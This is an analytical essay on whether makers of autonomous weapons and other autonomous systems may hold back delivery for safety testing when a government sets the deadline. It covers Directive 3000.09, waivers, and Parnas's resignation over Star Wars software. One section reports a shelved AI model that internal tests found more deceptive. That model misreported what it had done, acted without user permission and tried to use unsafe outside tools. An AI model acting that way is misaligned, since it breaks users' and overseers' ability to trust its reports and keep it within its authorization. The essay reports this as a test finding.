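# Delaying autonomous systems for safety testing when a government client sets the deadline

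## How governments set deadlines for autonomous systems, and how such systems are tested

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Armed forces want such systems to attack targets, clear mines, carry supplies and shoot down drones, and they usually want them by a fixed date. Testing is hard to fit to a fixed date because engineers who find a fault late must revise the design and then test the new version. If the deadline arrives before testing is finished, somebody has to choose between handing over a system that has not been fully tested and making the government wait.

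The government client and the developer both influence that choice. The client is the ministry, armed service or agency that orders the system, pays for it and sets its deadlines. The developer is the company or team that builds it, including its engineers, who may judge the system differently from their employer. The client is working towards fielding, which means handing the system to the people who will use it in real operations.

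Much of the dispute concerns weapons. US Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. It classes weapons that engage only targets an operator has selected as semi-autonomous. An operator who sends a weapon against a particular formation of tanks has selected a target group, so the weapon is semi-autonomous. If the operator instead sends it to look for a certain model of tank, it counts as autonomous, because the operator has not selected a particular group. In many drones of the Russia–Ukraine war, software takes control for the last 500 metres of the approach, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). Under the US definitions, such a drone is still semi-autonomous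 as long as a person picked the target beforehand. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the push to put AI into weapons has exposed a lack of any agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

The Pentagon requested $55 billion in fiscal 2027 for the working group that develops its unmanned vehicles and autonomous weapons, up from $225 million the year before, Military Times reported. Revised US targeting doctrine from April 2026 states that the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not currently select or strike targets on its own.

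### From prototype to fielding

Suppose a company has built a prototype drone. Soldiers launch it over an area, where it searches for armoured vehicles and strikes the ones it finds without asking anyone for approval. The drone would still have to meet many requirements under Directive 3000.09 before soldiers may use it in a war.

Before the drone can enter formal development, the stage at which a rough design becomes a product, three people have to approve it: the under secretary of defense for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second most senior military officer. They judge from the design and plans whether commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." They also consider whether the drone will keep to the area and time its operators intended, and break off or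 ask for instructions if it cannot, and whether the way it picks targets accounts for the risk to everyone else nearby. They check that a test plan exists and that lawyers have done a preliminary review, but they do not yet require evidence that the drone works.

The next stage is developmental testing, which finds faults during design and checks whether the system meets its specification. For the drone, engineers would want to know whether the recognition software can tell a tank from a tractor at the heights and in the light that the specification names, and what the drone does when it loses track of its position. The directive also makes some demands that did not arise with older weapons. Testers must analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning behaviour that nobody designed and that appears only when the parts work together. They must also attack the software more than once, as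 a hostile hacker would, and confirm that the drone's algorithms can take in new data quickly, so that engineers can correct bad behaviour once they discover it.

In operational testing, typical users try the system in realistic conditions to learn whether it works in its intended use. Ordinary soldiers launch the drone while a mock enemy jams its signals and puts out decoys. A drone that meets its full specification can still fail, because the specification left out something that matters in the field or because a tired operator misreads the screen. The Pentagon has a separate office for this work under the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who approves the operational test plans of the largest programmes and any others placed under the office's oversight. Operational testing comes near the end of the sequence, so if the fielding date does not move, earlier delays tend to shorten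 the time left for it.

Lawyers then complete their review. They ask whether the weapon complies with domestic and international law, and above all with the law of war.

Finally the drone goes back to the senior officials, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment now replacing the one for research. Plans were enough at the earlier meeting, but now the officials have to verify that tests assessed the drone's reliability and effectiveness under realistic conditions, that engineers have shown they can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour, that its operators have adequate training, and that somebody will monitor it in service. If the officials do not approve, the directive's flow chart ends with the instruction not to field the system.

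Testing continues even then. The directive treats a system's software as a set of operating states (for the drone, these include searching, tracking and attacking) and the permitted transitions between them. If a state is added or changed, the system needs further tests, which the operational test office directs. If the transitions change, the operational test of the whole system may have to be repeated. An update that a software company would release in an afternoon can therefore mean revising much of the schedule.

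In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of ten officials who work on ten military AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor their project continuously after deployment, and six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample is small, since there are more than 300 projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage. The answers about monitoring seem to us more worrying than the answers about risks, because a good team also finds risks.

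### What Directive 3000.09 leaves open

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the original directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Kathleen Hicks, a later deputy secretary, approved the current text in January 2023. Its testing rules apply whatever purchasing route a programme takes, so they still cover a drone that a service classes as a prototype and sends to the front.

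The directive sets no pass mark, number of test hours or minimum duration. It requires tests to give "sufficient confidence" and the chance of an unintended engagement to be reduced to "acceptable levels". Until someone turns those phrases into readiness criteria, the test results, fixed in advance, that a system must reach before release, a developer and a client can read the same test report and disagree about whether the drone is ready. The directive also does not cover unarmed vehicles, cyber tools or any other autonomous system that is not a weapon. Autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming attack need no senior review if they fire only at objects and an operator supervises them. The directive assigns duties only to officials and commanders inside the department, so a company that thinks its own drone is unready has no formal part in the reviews.

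A waiver is an official's decision to set a testing or review requirement aside. In cases of "urgent military need", which the directive does not define, paragraph 4.2 allows any of the three under secretaries, or the vice chairman, to "request a Deputy Secretary of Defense waiver of the requirements in this section". "This section" covers the reviews, and the waiver extends to the policy paragraph that establishes the two senior reviews. It does not cover the duty to test, which is in the preceding section, or the services' duty to obtain a legal review, which is set out elsewhere. On paper, a waived drone must still be tested, but the waiver removes the step at which three senior officials must look at the results and can refuse.

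According to the summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, Congress has since required the secretary of defense to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any waiver, giving the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. Because the notice comes after the decision, it would not slow a waiver down, though an official who expects to explain a decision may take more care over it.

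There is no public record from which to judge whether the reviews catch unready systems or how long they take. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo one. Breaking Defense (2023) pointed out that this could mean either that no proposed weapon had met the conditions for review or that those that did had received waivers. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked about particular weapons after the update, the department declined to comment, and Human Rights Watch (2023) described an official giving much the same answer at a briefing for civil society groups.

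The directive may soon change. At a Senate hearing in May 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that the policy "absolutely needs updating", citing new capabilities, the threat from adversaries and lessons from the war with Iran. Senator Joni Ernst said at the same hearing that AI-driven targeting and autonomous munitions were coming together faster than the directive was designed for, Military Times reported. On 5 June, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump gave the department 90 days to update the directive. The memorandum orders the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and also calls for rigorous testing, but it does not explain what should happen when the two conflict. A week later Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that he was concerned a rapid revision could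 speed up fielding and shorten testing.

The Pentagon missed the president's 90-day deadline for replacing the 2023 text. No new version had appeared by the end of September, almost four weeks after the deadline, according to RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»*, a Russian-language account of Washington Post reporting.

No treaty sets a common standard, so for now each government decides how much testing is enough. Mother Jones reported that nearly 100 countries pressed for binding rules on autonomous weapons at a UN conference in Geneva in November 2026, but the rules needed every member's agreement, and the meeting ended with a plan for two more years of talks. Delegates had already weakened the draft at an earlier session. American and Russian diplomats removed the requirements that such systems work predictably and reliably, according to RTVI, which cited three unnamed people who spoke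 to the Post.

### Four kinds of pressure

Deadlines reach developers in different ways, and the differences affect what a developer can reasonably do about them.

- A contract milestone is a date in an agreement by which the developer must deliver or demonstrate something, usually in order to be paid. The US Army, for example, wants autonomous combat vehicles and breaching systems in the field by fiscal 2028, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, and a target like that reaches a company as a delivery clause.
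- A date chosen for political reasons comes from leaders who want to show progress or send a signal, and nobody has worked it out from a test schedule. Replicator, which Hicks announced in August 2023, was to field thousands of autonomous vehicles by 2026 to keep pace with China, as Bajak (2023), in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, reported.
- A wartime need starts with forces in the field. In American usage an urgent operational need is a request for equipment whose absence is costing lives or endangering a mission, and a memo of September 2026 on defences against drones gives lawyers ten days to review such weapons, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*.
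- A threatened penalty adds a cost for the developer who does not comply. The June memorandum directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies.

The categories overlap. Replicator's date had both a security and a political argument behind it, and we would hesitate to say how much each mattered. The newest American example is a deadline for a headquarters rather than a system. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that the new command is to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027, a year and a day after Hegseth announced it.

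Still, the consequences of delay depend on the kind of pressure behind the deadline. The parties can renegotiate a milestone, and missing a political date mostly causes embarrassment, but when soldiers are dying for lack of the equipment, waiting also harms people. A penalty makes delay more expensive for the company, but it doesn't make the troops' need more urgent. Only wartime need resembles the ground for a waiver in Directive 3000.09. But the directive doesn't define that ground, so officials could try to apply it to a political date, and the waiver is granted by the deputy secretary, the same office that set Replicator's date.

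The scope of the penalty in the June memorandum is unclear. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reads it as aimed at AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The text does not list late delivery as a ground for termination. But one of the policies it protects is that the most advanced models reach national security staff "without delay", so a company that postponed repeatedly might have reason to worry. The threat is credible, since by October 2026 a US appeals court had upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of the AI company Anthropic, according to a headline in C4ISRNet's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

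### What a developer can do

Suppose the imaginary drone's deadline is a month away and its operational tests are half finished. The company could respond in several ways, each leaving the client less control over the decision than the one before.

The mildest option for a developer that has not finished testing is to deliver on time and warn the client in writing, listing the tests that have not been run and the failures that might follow. The client can respond with a risk acceptance, a signed statement in which a named official accepts a known hazard and explains why. The client still makes the decision, but it can no longer claim that it did not know about the risks.

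The company can also deliver on time and limit how the drone is used. It might remove the mode in which the drone picks its own targets, so that a soldier has to select each vehicle. As a semi-autonomous weapon, the drone would then need no senior review under Directive 3000.09. That exemption covers only weapons with no autonomous mode at all, however, so hiding the mode behind a menu would probably not be enough. The client would also have to accept the limit, because the company could not easily enforce it remotely. The June memorandum directs agencies to ensure that no supplier can disable or degrade a system on which troops depend.

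The company can postpone by holding the drone back until it meets its readiness criteria and telling the client which results are missing and when they might come. It can also decline, either by refusing to supply the version the client wants or by giving up the contract. Resigning and going public are further steps, taken mostly by individual engineers, often after their company has overruled them. Secrecy rules may restrict what they can reveal.

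A developer who postpones delivery of an autonomous drone is making a claim about evidence, and some test result would change its answer. A developer who declines to deliver at all, because it objects to machines choosing whom to kill or does not trust this government with them, would give the same answer after a perfect test. Arguments about deadlines concern postponement. The two can look identical on the day the drone fails to arrive, but asking the developer which test result would be enough usually distinguishes them. If the developer names a standard that no weapon could meet, such as a guarantee that the drone will never strike the wrong vehicle, the postponement has become a permanent refusal. The directive requires less than that, since its definition of failure rules out the reading that a weapon should reach the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets".

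## The case for holding back a system that has not been shown to work

A developer that postpones overrides a date that officials set on behalf of a government, so it needs a stronger reason than unease. The argument for holding back, in its most defensible version, has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The developer knows the system's faults better than anyone else who could stop the release.
2. The people whom those faults would endanger have not agreed to the risk.
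3. A developer that releases a system vouches for it, which means telling the client and the users that it is fit for the work they intend.
4. Nobody may vouch for a dangerous thing without good grounds to trust it.
5. So a developer that lacks those grounds must not release the system, whatever date the client has set.

This argument concerns only whether the system works, so a developer can make it while accepting everything the client says about the enemy. Each of its premises needs some qualification, though.

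The company that built the imaginary drone knows which tests it skipped and which failures kept coming back, but the client may know more about the enemy's newest jammer or how exhausted soldiers treat a control screen. Builders are also poor judges of their own work. Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, warned that programmers "cannot be trusted to test their own programs adequately", which is why large firms employ separate testers. So the premise holds only in a narrower form, that the developer knows some things the client will learn only if the developer discloses them. That supports a duty to disclose those things more directly than it supports a right to withhold the system.

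Soldiers consent to danger in general when they enlist, but they cannot inspect a drone's software and can rarely refuse the equipment they are issued. A farmer who drives a tractor through the search area has not consented to any risk. An elected government can plausibly accept risks for its own troops and citizens, but the farmer may live in another country. But the troops also have not consented to going without the drone while the company finishes its tests. The lack of consent is a reason to take care over who bears a risk, and it does not automatically favour waiting.

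Delivering a finished product normally implies that it works. A developer can avoid misleading the ministry by providing a written warning and obtaining a signed risk acceptance, but the warning may not accompany the drone. A lieutenant who opens the crate six months later sees a weapon that her own army issued and reasonably assumes that somebody checked it. This argument is enough to rule out delivery without a warning. Ruling out delivery with a warning requires a further premise, that a supplier shares responsibility for harm it foresees even after warning the buyer. Many people would accept that premise for a drone likely to strike farmers, but fewer would for a mine-clearing robot that often breaks down.

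Contractors and customers both do harm when they keep their doubts to themselves. As a consultant to the US Navy and its contractors, Parnas had seen professionals take approaches they thought unwise because their customers asked for them. He had also seen customers adopt positions they did not understand because they thought the contractors believed in them.

Directive 3000.09 requires "sufficient confidence" but does not specify what counts as good grounds for it. Parnas and a panel of his former colleagues debated that question in unusual detail over missile defence.

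### Parnas and the missile shield

In March 1983 President Reagan asked scientists for a way to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The resulting research programme was the Strategic Defense Initiative, soon nicknamed Star Wars. Sensors and weapons, many of them in orbit, would find Soviet missiles in flight, separate warheads from decoys, assign a weapon to each target and check whether it had hit. Battle-management software would coordinate this work. A missile's engines burn for only a few minutes, and the final chance to intercept a warhead may last 40 seconds, so people would have had little time to intervene.

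In May 1985 the Pentagon office in charge of the Strategic Defense Initiative asked David Parnas to join an advisory panel on the software for $1,000 a day, Parnas (1988) recalled in *SDI*. He had helped to develop the battle program for the Navy's A-7 aircraft, still advised the Navy and did not object to weapons work in general, The New York Times (1985) reported. After the panel's first meeting he decided that nobody could make the software trustworthy. He resigned on 28 June and sent eight short essays with his letter. He wrote that engineers had a duty to reply that "we have no technological magic" that would do what the president asked. The letter and essays reached the White House, and an index in the Reagan Library's *Matlock Chron (Approved/Disapproved) September 1985 (3/6)* (1985) lists them among the papers of Jack Matlock of the National Security Council staff.

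His reasoning began with the difference between software and older kinds of engineering. In a continuous system, small changes in the inputs cause small changes in the outputs, so engineers who have loaded a beam with nine tonnes and with eleven can be fairly sure how it will behave under ten. Software has an enormous number of separate states, and a tiny change in the input can put it into one that no tester has ever seen. Engineers therefore cannot infer its behavior between tested inputs as they can for the beam.

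Useful software exists all the same, Parnas argued, because programming is a craft of trial and error. People test a program, put it to use and repair it as it fails. He described programmers travelling by helicopter to Navy ships, and debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam. Companies release software once the rate of new errors has slowed "to one that management considers acceptable". The missile shield could not have matured in this way, for several reasons:

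- Nobody could stage a full nuclear attack as a rehearsal, so the first realistic test would have been the war itself.
- The software had to assume things about enemy missiles and decoys that the enemy could change on the day.
- The battle would end before anyone could find a fault and correct it.
- The attack would destroy some of the sensors, computers and links, and the designers could not know which ones.
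- The calculations had strict time limits, yet nobody could work out the heaviest load they would have to carry.

Parnas also considered the usual remedies. The only programs he had seen proved correct were well under 500 lines long, and a proof needs a trustworthy specification, which nobody could write for this system. The rule-based artificial intelligence of the day produced programs whose behaviour was hard to predict. Better working methods reduced errors but did not eliminate them or the need for testing. In 1977 two Navy laboratories had asked Parnas to demonstrate the methods that he and other academics recommended. The project was supposed to take two to four years, but it was still running in 1985.

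More time would not have changed his answer, so by the usual measure his position was a permanent refusal. Yet his standard was ordinary. He wrote that no large software system had ever gone into service without extensive testing under realistic conditions. The system's mission made such testing impossible. A developer who asks for a test that nobody can run may be hiding an objection to the whole project, but may also be correct that the system cannot be adequately tested.

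The rest of the panel, which took the name Eastport Study Group, disagreed. Its report, *Summer Study 1985* (1985), concluded that the software could be built with technology that could be ready within several years. The members conceded that any program of that size would contain errors and that no full-scale test was possible short of war.

Planners trusted America's own nuclear missiles, although nobody had run a full-scale test of those either. If one type of missile has been on target in 16 of 20 trials, planners can expect roughly the same rate from the whole force, because one missile's failure does not usually cause another's. The group wanted a defence with the same property, so it proposed battle groups of satellites that depended very little on one another. Engineers could then test a small part and infer how the whole would perform. Tight coordination, which among other things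 keeps two weapons from shooting at the same target, improved performance by only about 20 percent in certain cases, so designers could give up much of it. Engineers would also feed simulated attacks to the satellites after launch and build the system to tolerate the errors that remained.

The group was as critical as Parnas of the designs that contractors had actually presented. It judged them infeasible because they demanded "excessively sophisticated software" and could not be adequately tested.

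Evidence about the parts supports a conclusion about the whole only if the parts fail independently. Missiles mostly break down for separate reasons, but a hundred satellites running the same program share its mistakes, and a decoy that fools one of them may fool them all. Parnas had already raised this problem. In his experience, software that keeps working after partial failure had succeeded only where failures were predictable, rare and independent, and where there was spare capacity and flexible time limits. He thought the shield met none of those conditions. The group recommended extensive redundancy and cross-checking, which would catch some shared errors, but it did not show that failures would be independent enough, and Parnas seems to have had the better argument on that point. The group was more persuasive in arguing that testability depends heavily on design. A developer who says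 that a system cannot be tested should also say whether a simpler version could be.

The two sides also judged the shield by different purposes. Parnas took the president's words literally and asked for extremely high confidence that the system would work on first use. The Eastport Study Group did not expect early deployments to be nearly perfect, but thought they would be useful if they made Soviet planners less certain that an attack would succeed. A shield that let some missiles through might serve that purpose and still fail to protect a city that relied on it.

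Simulation was another point of disagreement. In a letter, the artificial intelligence pioneer John McCarthy (1985) argued that engineers could make simulated battles harder than real ones. Engineers can do this only for the problems they think of. Parnas was worried about the problems they would not think of, which a simulator would not expose if the people who wrote it had the same blind spots as the programmers.

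The exchange became personal. McCarthy accused the critics of "speaking beyond their competence" to help opponents of the programme. Replying for the group in *Star Wars Software*, Cohen and Seitz said Parnas was pursuing a "crusade". Parnas had written that every member of the panel stood to profit if the programme continued. The United States never built the shield Reagan described, so combat never settled the dispute over its software.

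### What the professional codes require

The resignation became a teaching case, and Bowyer (2002) described a course module about it for computing students. The computing profession's most direct written rule on the subject is clause 1.03 of the *Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice*, which the Association for Computing Machinery and the IEEE Computer Society issued in 1999. Under this clause, engineers shall "approve software only if they have a well-founded belief that it is safe", meets its specifications and passes appropriate tests. Other clauses require them to weigh their own interests, and those of their employer, client and users, against "the public good" (clause 1.02), and to disclose dangers to the appropriate people or authorities.

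Under ACM's general code for computing professionals, revised in 2018, a system whose future risks nobody can reliably predict should be reassessed frequently as it changes in use, or else not be deployed. Under the code of the National Society of Professional Engineers, an American body, engineers whose judgement is overruled in circumstances that endanger life or property must notify their employer or client and any other appropriate authority. The engineers who advised against launching the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 were in that position when their managers overruled them.

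These rules support the argument for holding back, but they leave its hardest questions open. The 1999 code does not specify who decides which tests are "appropriate". The "public good" includes both the farmer with the tractor and the soldiers waiting for the drone, so a client can appeal to clause 1.02 as easily as an engineer can. The clause on approval applies only to engineers who are asked for it. If managers can ship the drone without an engineer's approval, the engineer can follow the code by withholding it and still not prevent the drone from being sent to the front.

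The duty to notify another authority is also difficult to fulfil in defence work. The authority for a bridge might be a city building department, but for a secret weapon it might be the ministry that set the deadline. An engineer who wants to notify someone else, such as a legislative committee, has to find a body that may lawfully hear the details.

Enforcement of the codes is weak. Parnas (1994), in *Professional responsibilities of software engineers*, noted that many people enter the field without an engineering education or professional registration, so they have no licence to lose. The codes were also not drafted as contract terms. The short version of the IEEE-CS/ACM Joint Task Force's *Code of Ethics* presents the detailed clauses as examples of how broad aspirations should change the way engineers act. An engineer can cite clause 1.03 to a manager, but the clause gives the company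 no right to miss a delivery date.

### The reasons developers give

Developers who refuse to hurry usually give one or more of five reasons, and a client can answer some of them much more easily than others.

The most obvious reason to hold back a system is that it fails too often, or that nobody knows how often it fails. Parnas gave this reason, as did Anthropic when it argued that current AI models were not dependable enough for fully autonomous weapons. More tests or a better design can resolve this objection, so it is the natural reason to postpone a system.

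A duty to users and bystanders is about who gets hurt when the system fails, so a drone with a given error rate might be acceptable over open sea but not over farmland. The client can sometimes address this concern without more testing by restricting where soldiers may use the drone. The company then has to trust soldiers to obey the restriction even when they are under attack and want to ignore it.

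Honesty about test results matters most when a client asks the company to certify unfinished testing as complete. The certificate would be false however urgent the military need, so the company should refuse to sign it. But honesty alone does not require the company to withhold the drone, because it can deliver an untested drone with paperwork that describes it as untested.

Legal exposure is the risk of lawsuits or prosecution, either because the drone kills the wrong people or because the company billed for tests it never ran. A board has to take this risk seriously, but it carries the least moral weight of the five because the government could promise to cover the company's losses without making the drone any safer.

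Some developers also argue that rushed systems harm the country that fields them. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, makes this argument most fully in *Technology Roulette* (2018), a paper for the think tank CNAS. He accepts that the US military has strong reasons to seek a technological lead, but argues that superiority "is not synonymous with security". He concludes from the history of nuclear weapons, aviation and digital systems that complex, opaque and novel technologies will produce accidents, emergent effects and sabotage. A technological lead does not prevent accidents, even if it deters rivals from attacking.

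Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon group that drafted the original autonomy directive, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2019 that belief in a military AI race would push every side to field unsafe systems, and that this was a greater danger than a country falling behind. When one country shortens its tests, the others have a reason to shorten theirs.

Both arguments are better addressed to governments than to companies. A minister who reads Danzig has a reason to set a later date, but a company has a much weaker reason to ignore the date it was given, because holding back one drone will not slow a foreign army and the company usually cannot see the intelligence on what that army is doing. The company can reasonably warn the client about the risk of escalation. But if it withholds a drone that has passed its tests solely because of strategic harm, it is substituting its own defence policy for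 the government's.

### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026 OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. The model was supposed to handle complex tasks without human help, which makes it an autonomous system, though not a weapon. OpenAI had set the launch date itself, and no client deadline is known to have been involved.

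In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had or had not done, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. It also went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe. The Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* reported that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had improved in some respects, such as laziness, but "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorization and reporting its work.

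These are serious faults in a system that works unsupervised. A model that misreports its own actions is harder to test and to use, because testers and users rely partly on its reports to find out what happened.

The delay was short. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, nearly two months after it scrapped the earlier model, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). In the meantime it had also paused training of its most capable systems, and resumed only after cutting off their internet access.

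The decision had a commercial cost because OpenAI was competing closely with Anthropic for business customers, and the news came out a day before its annual developer conference. It is some evidence that a large developer will act on bad test results when money is at stake. It is weak evidence about defence work, because OpenAI chose the date, set the standard and judged the result, and no soldiers were waiting for the model.

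Outsiders also cannot tell how strict the standard was. Jain said the model had scored worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, but the Wall Street Journal did not say which ones, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. A drone maker could easily adopt a rule against shipping software updates that are less safe than the last version, but the rule would not help with a first model, which has no predecessor.

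### Whether engineers would ever stop testing

Officials can reply that engineers will always want more tests as long as someone pays for them. Engineers also take the blame when a drone hits a tractor, but not when soldiers die while the drone is still in the laboratory. If the company alone decides when the evidence is sufficient, a deadline has little effect.

Testing cannot prove complex software free of faults, so a developer can always truthfully say that a system is not yet proven safe. But that does not mean engineers can never be satisfied. Parnas thought the military software in daily use, some of which he had helped write, was probably incorrect. He noted, however, that even small changes to the software in military aircraft went through extensive ground tests and then flights that closely approximated battle. He did not demand that the missile shield be perfect, but he wanted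 the same kind of evidence for it, which nobody could supply.

Companies also have incentives to avoid delay. They are often paid on delivery, and the managers who promised a date have staked their reputations on it. The Eastport Study Group, which did not oppose the missile programme, observed that some known techniques for limiting software errors had never been seriously tried because projects lacked the time and money. An official who discounts an engineer's caution as self-interest should discount a sales director's confidence for the same reason.

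The client and the developer should agree on readiness criteria when they agree on the date, before either knows how the tests will turn out. A company that later asks for more time should be able to name the criterion the system has not met, the harm that could follow, the time the remaining work will take and the result that would lead it to release the system. For the imaginary drone, it might say that the recognition software has not been flown over farmland in low sun, that it could mistake tractors for tanks there, and that three weeks of flights would show whether its error rate is below the figure in the contract. The client has good reason to insist on the date if the engineers cannot be that specific, or if the flights go well and the company asks for three more weeks anyway.

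Some faults will fall outside any criteria agreed in advance. If a drone does something during a trial that its developer neither designed nor predicted, the developer will have to ask for a test that is not in the contract. The client should consider that request, because it is based on something the drone did.

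## The case that the government should decide, and that delay is itself a danger

An official can insist on a deadline while accepting that the company knows its drone's faults, and even that three more weeks of test flights would be useful. The official's argument rests on three other claims: that elected governments, rather than suppliers, are entitled to accept risks on the public's behalf; that the government client knows what the enemy can do and the developer mostly does not; and that people can die because a system is absent as well as because it fails. Officials tend to make these claims together, but any of them could be true without the others, and they support different conclusions.

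### Who may accept the risk

Every weapon has some chance of failing, so someone has to decide how much risk is tolerable. On this view, the decision belongs to people voters can remove. The White House memorandum of June 2026 attributes public trust in the military to "an unbroken chain of command and accountability" that begins with elections and ends with the troops who carry out a mission. A supplier is outside that chain. If the imaginary drone kills a farmer, legislators can question the general who ordered its use and voters can vote out the government that bought it, but the public has no comparable power over the company's directors.

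Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has argued this more forcefully than anyone else in the department. *Emil Michael, the Silicon Valley exec turned Trump official leading the war* (Lazarus, 2026) reports his warning that no private company should be able to dictate the military's options. He was criticizing Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The Cipher Brief reported that he later told senators Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had agreed to contracts covering all lawful uses, which he took as a sign that the terms were reasonable. Their agreement shows that the terms were commercially acceptable, but it is not evidence that any particular system was ready.

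Fortune (2026) reported that Michael also worried that a rogue developer could "poison the model" so that it no longer worked for the military. That would be a serious abuse, but it is different from delay. When a company openly holds back a drone and lists the missing tests, the ministry can change its plans or buy from someone else, whereas it may not discover that a drone has been sabotaged until the drone fails in battle.

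Senator Elissa Slotkin, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that questioned Michael in May, agrees with him that companies shouldn't set the rules. She did not believe that "a private-sector company should get to decide what the rules are", Military Times reported, but she thought it was Congress's job to provide "left and right limits". Her argument leaves the decision with the elected government as a whole, including Congress, which can overrule the department, rather than with the department alone, as Michael's does. She compared AI with the atomic bomb, which the government paid for and built itself. Private firms now do most of the work on AI and drones, so the government has less direct control over what gets built. Slotkin may soon have more influence, because Democrats take control of the Senate in January 2027 and the senior Democrats on its armed services subcommittees are in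 line to chair them, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

The government's claim to authority is strong, but officials can accept only the risks they know about. If a general signs for a drone without knowing that it confuses tractors with tanks in low sun, he has not accepted that risk on anyone's behalf. So the more firmly a government insists on its right to decide, the more it needs candid test reports from its suppliers.

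### What the client knows about the threat

A drone company knows its own test results but doesn't see the ministry's intelligence reports, casualty figures or war plans. Michael told the May hearing that the United States led China in AI by six to twelve months, and that Chinese developers were copying American models cheaply and removing their safeguards. He also wanted autonomous systems that could find mines in the Strait of Hormuz, a need he linked to the war with Iran. An engineer at a mine-clearing company could read about the strait in a newspaper but would have little idea how many mines the navy expected to find there, or how soon.

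Michael's favourite example is Golden Dome, a planned missile shield with some of its weapons in orbit. He told the senators that an interceptor in space might hit a Chinese hypersonic missile in the first 90 seconds after launch, before the missile released decoys. He told Pirate Wires that people could not see the missile, choose a weapon and fire in that time, so software would have to. His dispute with Anthropic followed a debate about this programme, according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. Michael said in the same interview that the military was working out procedures for different levels of autonomy depending on the risk. That is sensible, since an interceptor firing at an object in space endangers far fewer bystanders than a drone searching for targets over farmland.

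The 90 seconds are a reason to build an autonomous interceptor, but not to test it less. If nobody has time to correct the software during an attack, more depends on what engineers learned beforehand, which was Parnas's complaint about the missile shield of the 1980s. Golden Dome also has its own deadline. Michael told the hearing that the president had been promised a demonstration that includes directed energy weapons, such as lasers, and that the main demonstration would come in the summer of 2028. In The Cipher Brief's account, he did not connect that date with anything China was expected to do.

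A company often cannot check an official's claim that classified intelligence makes the deadline urgent. The official may be right, or may be defending a date that a superior has already announced. The ministry can reduce the company's suspicion by briefing a few of its employees who hold security clearances.

### What an absent system costs

Officials who approve equipment usually have more to fear from a visible failure than from a slow approval. There is an inquiry if a jammer brings down a civilian aircraft, but an eight-month wait for a radio frequency may attract no attention, even if a hostile drone hits the base in the meantime. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wants officials to count both kinds of harm. In a January 2026 speech, he said that barriers, including test and evaluation, were "now treated as operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", according to Air University.

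He has a point, and there is evidence from past wars that waiting for equipment has cost lives. The relevant comparison is between the unfinished system and whatever the troops have now. If guards at a base have only rifles to use against drones, a jammer that works six times in ten could save some of them even though it failed its specification. But an armed drone that chose the right target six times in ten would be far worse than no drone, because its failures would kill people.

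Haste can also defeat its own purpose, because soldiers get no benefit from the early arrival of a drone they don't trust enough to use. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, call the removal of many Pentagon barriers to AI "long overdue", but argue that if nobody has mapped the ways a model fails, operators learn to distrust it and then work around it.

### When only some of the claims hold

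Suppose the government has the authority to accept the risk, but the threat is common knowledge and nobody will suffer if the drone is late. The official may still insist on the date, and the company, having disclosed the faults, has to comply or give up the work. But the official has no good reason to refuse the extra three weeks. The same can be true of a date chosen to show progress, as Replicator's partly was.

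If the client merely knows more about the threat, the two sides should exchange information. The ministry knows about the enemy's jammer and the company knows about its own software. Neither can judge the drone well alone, so knowing more about one part of the problem does not settle who should make the final decision.

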